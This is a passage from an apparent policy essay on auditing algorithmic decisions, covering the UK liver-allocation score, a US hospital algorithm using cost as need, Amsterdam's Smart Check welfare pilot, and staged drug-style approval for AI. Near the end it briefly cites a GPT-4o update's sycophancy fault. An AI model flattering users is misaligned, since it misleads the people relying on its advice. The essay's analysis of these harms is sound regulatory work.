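*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter published after the correction, brought the cancer problem to a wider medical readership. The age problem became widely known only in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal.

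A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The transplant service replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and 285 more by other routes. The 133 transplants disprove the specialist's claim, but they do not show that the score treats younger patients fairly, because the service did not say how many people of that age were waiting.

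The service then reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission from seven patient organisations, asked the service to publish the calculation, reconsider how it weighs age, and take quality of life into account. Some patients had described suicidal thoughts while waiting, a harm that a count of deaths doesn't include. The organisations were also still asking whether the 2022 correction had worked.

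The review's draft recommended a score based on need, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, supported these changes. It also complained that for more than five years the service had not made adjustments it had already agreed to. According to Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the review was complete by December 2025, and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter, was to help lead its implementation.

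### Spending as a stand-in for need

The best-known audit of this kind concerns an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specialist nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's care costs without using race, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of need.

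Care for Black patients in the United States cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The algorithm used cost to estimate need, so it ranked Black patients as needing less care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers estimated that selecting patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

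The researchers told the developer, which found the same pattern in its own national data. Together they tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score. In 2024, the US government issued a rule that prohibits health organisations receiving federal money from discriminating through such tools and requires them to look for tools that use race, sex or age as an input. A search limited to inputs would have missed this algorithm because the fault lay in what it predicted.

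### Why complaints would hardly have revealed either pattern

A patient who waits two years for a liver has no obvious reason to suspect the score, because livers are scarce, long waits are normal, and she does not see the offers that go to other people. If she dies, liver disease looks like the cause. A patient whom the US algorithm passed over would probably never have known that the programme existed. Even if she had, her case alone would have proved little, as with any skew across groups.

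Meredith made progress only after finding a web app, built by outside researchers, that calculates the score. She could then enter a different age or illness and see how the score changed. The patient group in 2015 found the fault by reading the proposed design, before there were any cases to complain about.

### When two fair measures disagree

An auditor with perfect records still has to decide what a fair result would be. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older patients are waiting for 100 livers. Without a transplant, 20% of the younger patients and 60% of the older ones would die within a year. Everyone who receives a liver survives the year. The audit finds the following:

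| | Younger patients | Older patients | Equal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received a liver | 25 of 100 | 75 of 100 | No |
| Died waiting | 15 of 100 | 15 of 100 | Yes |

The scheme gives younger and older patients the same chance of surviving the wait, but younger patients are much less likely to receive a transplant. Whether it is biased against the young therefore depends on which of these chances should be equal. The transplant service cannot make both equal, because older patients deteriorate faster. If it gave 50 livers to each group, 10 younger and 30 older patients would die.

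The real scheme resembles this example. After 2018, liver allocation shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups. The US algorithm also passed one test and failed another, since patients of different races with the same score went on to cost about the same but were not equally ill. Choosing between the tests is easier in this case because hardly anyone thinks spending matters more than illness in deciding who needs a nurse.

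Auditors should report several measures and explain which one they treat as decisive and why. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the public should have a say in that choice. They worry that organisations aim to maximise total benefit mainly because it is easy to calculate.

### What an audit needs

An audit first requires a complete record of each decision, including the people the system did not choose and the version of the rule in force. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, the change affected which patients appeared on the list of offers. An auditor who did not know the dates would mix offers from those days with the rest. The information in the record must also be current. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains that transplant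 centres must regularly update their patients' details so that the score can rank them properly.

Even good records will be missing some results. A benefits office learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates, so it cannot tell how many of the claims its software scored low were fraudulent. It could estimate this by also investigating a small random sample of them.

Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to, even if the system does not use that information. The transplant service records age and diagnosis, which made both patterns detectable. A benefits office that does not record which claimants care for a sick relative would be unable to check whether its software singles them out.

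To judge whether a rule does harm, an auditor has to compare it with another rule. The transplant service could rerun past offers with a ten-year horizon, or with a simpler score based on disease severity, as in the United States, and record who would have received each liver. The simulation could show who gains and who loses, but how long patients would have survived with a different liver would remain an estimate.

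If an office used a language model to rank claims, an auditor could rerun stored claims with only the claimant's age or sex changed, much as researchers swap the sexes in stories about couples. This test would miss a fault like the one in the US algorithm, which applied the same wrong measure of need to everyone.

Finally, someone must have both the power and the means to change the rule. For liver allocation, the British Liver Trust says the transplant service's medical director and senior managers make the final decision. They had that power throughout the years when agreed changes were not made, and PSC Support has called for better computer systems so that the next scheme can be changed faster. Amsterdam, by contrast, could simply end its welfare-fraud pilot.

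Public pressure can speed up a decision. On 2 December 2026, the NHS announced that children would get higher priority for hearts from adult donors, starting the following week. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reported that the old rule had placed children behind adults for these hearts, and that doctors and families had campaigned against it because children were waiting five times as long.

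## Staged approval and conditional release

The UK introduced its liver score nationally in one step, and the transplant service corrected the score's faults while patients were waiting. Drug regulators prefer staged approval, in which they allow wider use of a product step by step, with each step dependent on evidence from the last.

### How regulators release a drug in steps

After the three phases of trials, a regulator can also attach conditions to the approval itself. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 because people with HIV were dying while drugs went through full trials. As Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, such as the size of a tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must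 then run confirmatory trials. The FDA grants regular approval if these trials show that patients live longer or feel better, and can withdraw approval if they don't.

Regulators can also restrict who prescribes a drug. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors and pharmacies registered and that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. The European Union puts some new medicines under additional monitoring, usually for five years. Their leaflets carry an inverted black triangle and a request to report any suspected side effect.

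As a last resort, the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval. Most companies withdraw a drug when the FDA asks them to, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three that contested the withdrawal of an accelerated approval. Withdrawing Avastin's approval for breast cancer took 11 months, and withdrawing approval for Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, took 30. The third case, which came after Congress gave the FDA a faster procedure in 2022, took seven months.

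### What happened after approval

Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, so safety problems often emerge after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Their abstract (reproduced in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*) reports new safety problems with 71 of the drugs, or 32%. The first problem with each of these drugs came to light a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three drugs left the market for safety reasons. The FDA dealt with the other problems through 61 boxed warnings, its most prominent kind of warning, and 59 public safety notices.

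Drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate of such problems. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, looked at 52 cancer drugs and also counted ordinary additions to the warnings on a label. By that wider measure, 36 had a later safety problem, after a median of 2.2 years. The study did not compare them with regularly approved drugs. Closer attention may explain part of the figure, since 12 of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had asked for safety analyses in the confirmatory trials had a later problem, compared with 24 of the other 39.

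Drug companies have often finished the required studies late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 still had incomplete trials in May 2022. Of these, 35 had at least one overdue trial, including four with trials five to nearly 12 years overdue. Eglovitch (2023), in *Study*, reports separate research that found more than half of confirmatory studies missed their deadlines and companies faced few consequences. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found that studies in children were also often late. Companies had completed 55% of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, but only 24% by the original date.

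Since the 2022 reform, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. This helps because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug without it. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. The median delay was about 4.6 months, but seven were more than a year late. Their total is not comparable with the inspector general's, which counted drug applications rather than requirements. The longest delay, however, had fallen to just under five years. The FDA has also become more willing to act on failed trials. It withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and 25 after that.

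A regulator may struggle to remove a product that people have come to depend on. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in boys, received accelerated approval in 2023. It missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but the FDA gave it full approval for patients who could still walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency abruptly demanded that its maker stop shipping it. Parents protested, and the FDA allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk. Users attached to GPT-4o also complained when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

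### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a system for detecting welfare fraud in stages and then stopped it. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software to take over the caseworker's first screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the analysis behind that account.

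Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and recommended an investigation if the score was above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged an investigation worthwhile in more than half of those cases, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, so the training sample was unrepresentative.

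The city consulted its data protection officer, the firm Deloitte and the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The first two approved the experiment. In March 2022, the Participation Council asked the city to stop it, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some of the facts the council objected to, including age, and continued.

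The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the software wrongly flagged. Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

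By another measure, the software did worse for Dutch applicants. Of those it flagged, 39.6% had done nothing to justify an investigation, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. The city put more weight on its own measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to past applicants with a Western nationality whom staff had thought worth investigating, and to those with a non-Western nationality whom staff had cleared. It gave less weight to the rest. The software then wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the live pilot, the city wrote in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Dutch Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than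 the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

The pilot took place in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The software now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not checked for bias, and the reweighting had widened that gap. Smart Check sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing whom to send.

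According to the city's more favourable account, on openresearch.amsterdam, the software appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot may have been too small to settle the question of bias. Suppose the software wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, a rate 22% higher. Even if it treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the city would have needed about 2,000 men and 2,000 women.

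The Smart Check pilot may also have lacked a good comparison. Lighthouse Reports found that the software fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not tell whom the caseworkers would have flagged. The Pulitzer Center instead describes a person reviewing each application alongside the software.

The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out that the software discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

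Caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected, went back to screening applicants. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, says that a second person checks every decision on an application and that only four complaints since 2020 had contained the word "discrimination" in their description. The city had found the caseworkers' bias because it needed something to compare the software with, not through the complaints.

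### A path with four stages

Smart Check's first test found a serious bias before the software affected anyone, but the city then moved to live use with too few cases to interpret the results. The table sets out a slower path for software that scores benefit claims. The thresholds are only examples.

| Stage | Evidence needed | Threshold to advance | Trigger to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Silent running: the software scores claims, but staff decide without seeing the scores | Investigation results for flagged claims and for a random sample of the rest, with at least 2,000 claims from each main group | It finds as many errors as caseworkers with fewer wrong flags, and wrongly flags no group more often than they do | It wrongly flags one group twice as often as another |
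| 2. Advice: staff see the score and decide | Decisions on a random half of claims with the score and half without | Staff make fewer wrong referrals with the score, and reject most of the false scores that testers plant | Staff accept planted false scores as readily as real ones |
| 3. Limited use: a few randomly chosen districts | Appeals, complaints, and interviews with claimants six months later | Claimants suffer no more harm than in the other districts | The score probably caused a lasting loss, such as an eviction |
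| 4. General use | The same measures, plus a yearly outside audit | The regulator renews permission each year | Harm rises above an agreed limit, or the provider changes the software without permission |

The random sample in stage 1 is meant to catch what the software missed, as in an audit. The planted scores in stage 2 test whether the human decision is a real safeguard. Caseworkers with a long queue may simply adopt the software's preference, as the specialists who used an AI coding agent usually did. Airports run a similar test by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags to check that screeners are paying attention.

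A chatbot works without a caseworker, so the first two stages need adapting. In silent running, a developer could give the new version the openings of stored conversations and show its replies only to reviewers. The new version would advance if it judged absent people no more often than the current one and warned of danger at least as often. Testing would stop if any reply advised someone to stay with a violent partner. In stage 2, helpline counsellors could see the new version's suggestions and decide what to tell the caller. It would advance if independent reviewers found fewer faults in the counsellors' advice with the suggestions than without them. Testing would stop if counsellors began passing on its mistakes.

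In stage 3, the developer could offer the chatbot to adults who agree to a follow-up after three months. The chatbot could first advise on disputes where a mistake is easier to undo, such as a quarrel with a flatmate. If 3,000 users report no serious harm, the rate among such users is probably below 1 in 1,000. The study should enrol some pairs of flatmates to record harm to both people. The developer would pause the release after one serious harm that the advice probably caused. General use would follow stage 3, with weekly checks of the logs and an earlier version ready to replace the new one.

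In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, propose similar steps for medical AI, including silent trials, pilots and staged rollouts. They want clinicians and developers to set each product's passing marks together according to its risk, and doubt that complaints alone would reveal enough problems after release. Morley and colleagues suggest defining the intended outcomes publicly before development begins, so that developers cannot switch to more convenient ones later. Claimants should also help set the passing marks for a benefits system.

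A developer should need stronger evidence to advance a system to the next stage of release than a regulator needs to pause it. With only 1,600 applications, Amsterdam could not determine whether Smart Check was biased. Under this rule, the software would have gone back to silent running, in which its outputs do not affect decisions.

### Approval by law

A developer could follow these stages voluntarily, or a law could require them. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires tests and can block a product based on the results. Under such a system, companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is probably higher than their own. They also have reason to cooperate with the regulator on a current product, because they will need approval for the next one.

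Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would transfer easily to the most advanced AI models. Drug regulation relies on a product that stays the same, a manageable number of known companies, and harms that researchers know how to measure. Anyone with access to an AI model's weights can modify it, and the company that deploys a model may not have built it. Testers can also miss a danger that nobody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators tested financial institutions against bad scenarios, but no scenario included a severe enough fall in house prices.

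Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. A study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that companies had fulfilled, after five years, only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments for drugs approved in 2008. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they recommend first learning from other forms of AI regulation and improving the tests.

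Their doubts apply fully to a chatbot that gives moral advice, but less to a benefits office, because the office is a known organisation that uses one system for one purpose, and an auditor can measure how often its flags are wrong.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic and sets out a full procedure, based mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating where the developer could release it and what safety measures must continue.

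The proposal acknowledges large gaps. Developers might use an unapproved model internally, nobody has a complete list of requirements, and many requirements lack reliable experiments. The computing threshold is a further problem for moral judgments. The proposal addresses large-scale dangers such as bioweapons, so it covers only the biggest models. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant and would never have come near the threshold, although its use could have led to investigators visiting people's homes.

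Another option is a licence that expires. The European Union's conditional approval for medicines lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a drug stays on sale until the agency acts, so the company loses little if its trial is slow. If a benefits office's permission to use the software ended after a year, the office would have to produce its audit or switch the software off.

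Regulators might renew licences automatically to avoid disruption, because people already depend on the product. A regulator could reduce that pressure by requiring an office that uses the software to keep enough trained staff to work without it. For a chatbot, it could require the developer to return users to the last approved version. Expiry dates also need to match the time it takes to gather evidence. In 2023, China proposed a maximum of four years for confirmatory drug trials, but *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* recommends setting the period separately for each drug, because some trials take much longer than others.

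### Which updates need fresh approval?

A chatbot may change every few weeks, so a regulator that reviewed every update in full would always be behind. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use.

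A plan for a moral-judgment system could sort updates into three groups. The developer could freely fix a billing page or a typo. It could change the system prompt, the memory feature or the training within agreed limits, if the new version passed a fixed set of tests and the developer published the results. A new underlying model, a new use, or a move from advising staff to deciding for them would need fresh approval.

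The tests have to be large enough to detect a modest change. If an update made a chatbot call an absent partner abusive in 12% of quarrels instead of 10%, the developer would need about 3,800 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would need fewer if both versions answered the same conversations.

The developer should compare each update with the version the regulator approved as well as with the previous version. If the limit is a rise of one percentage point per update, twelve updates could each pass and together raise the rate from 10% to 22%.

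The US aviation regulator certified Boeing's 737 MAX as a modification of an older aircraft. During development, Boeing made a new piece of flight-control software more powerful, and some of the regulator's safety engineers did not know. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A change control plan would therefore need inspectors who can see the developer's internal records and decide for themselves whether a change is minor.

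The GPT-4o update is a harder case because a plan might well have classed all the update's components as routine. A requirement to test the combined update for sycophancy would probably have caught the fault, but the plan would have included that requirement only if someone had thought of sycophancy when writing it.

### One model with countless uses

People can ask the same model about a tax form, a poem or a dying parent, and no regulator could test every use. Drug regulators face a smaller version of this problem, and they approve a drug for particular uses. When the FDA withdrew its approval of Avastin for breast cancer, the drug stayed approved for other cancers.

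A regulator could approve a model only for scoring benefit claims in one city. The city's benefits office would be responsible for testing it on local claims. Carpenter and Ezell warn that organisations using a model often lack the information to test it properly, so the developer should have to supply its own test results and the model version.

Staged approval works badly for general chatbots because people can easily use them for unapproved purposes. A doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but a man can ask a homework app whether to take in his father without consulting anyone. A regulator could concentrate on a few subjects with heavy use and frequent faults in the logs, such as relationships, and require every widely used chatbot to pass tests on them. Most subjects would remain untested, and people could still run open-weight models at home without approval.

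### The cost of waiting

Delaying approval can also cause harm. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied about 179,000 older Americans who received cancer drugs under accelerated approval. They estimated that early access gave these patients about 76,000 extra years of life in total, with three approvals accounting for 68% of the gain. But more than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no proven survival benefit, and 17% took them for uses that the FDA or the company later withdrew.

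If a few good moral-advice systems provide most of the benefit, a regulator that delayed every system would lose most of that benefit during the delay. Staged release reduces that loss because some people can use a system while researchers study it. A deadline for a decision at each stage would also help, since a cautious official could otherwise keep asking for more data.

The harm from delay also depends on what people would use instead. Amsterdam's applicants faced biased caseworkers while they waited, and someone who cannot ask a chatbot may ask an unkind relative or nobody. But a faster launch would not necessarily have helped the applicants. At the pilot's pace, the city would have needed roughly eight months to a year to collect the 4,000 applications in the example above, which is close to the extra time the project's manager wanted. It could have used silent running for that period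 without needlessly investigating anyone.

### Approval as a moral endorsement

People might take official approval as a ruling that a system's moral views are correct. Developers would advertise the approval, and a user might trust advice about her marriage because a government had approved the chatbot. The FDA requires the labels of drugs with accelerated approval to describe the uncertainty about their benefits. A chatbot could carry a similar notice, explaining that the regulator had checked whether the chatbot asks for missing facts and warns of danger, but had not judged whether its advice is right.

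Many users would probably ignore the notice, just as people in the experiments by Landes and colleagues were swayed by AI advice despite distrusting AI. But limiting the approval tests to faults in the process would at least prevent the government from choosing the verdicts.

Approving a system also implies that its task is acceptable, and some people reject the task. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on Smart Check, thought it was wrong to use AI on welfare applicants, however well it performed. Safeguards may not change such views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI.

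None of the four stages can settle this disagreement, so elected representatives should hear from the people the task would affect and then vote on it before silent running begins. Amsterdam's council members learned about Smart Check in the month the live pilot was due to start, after years of work and a formal objection from the Participation Council. De Zwart asked why the city did not build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.
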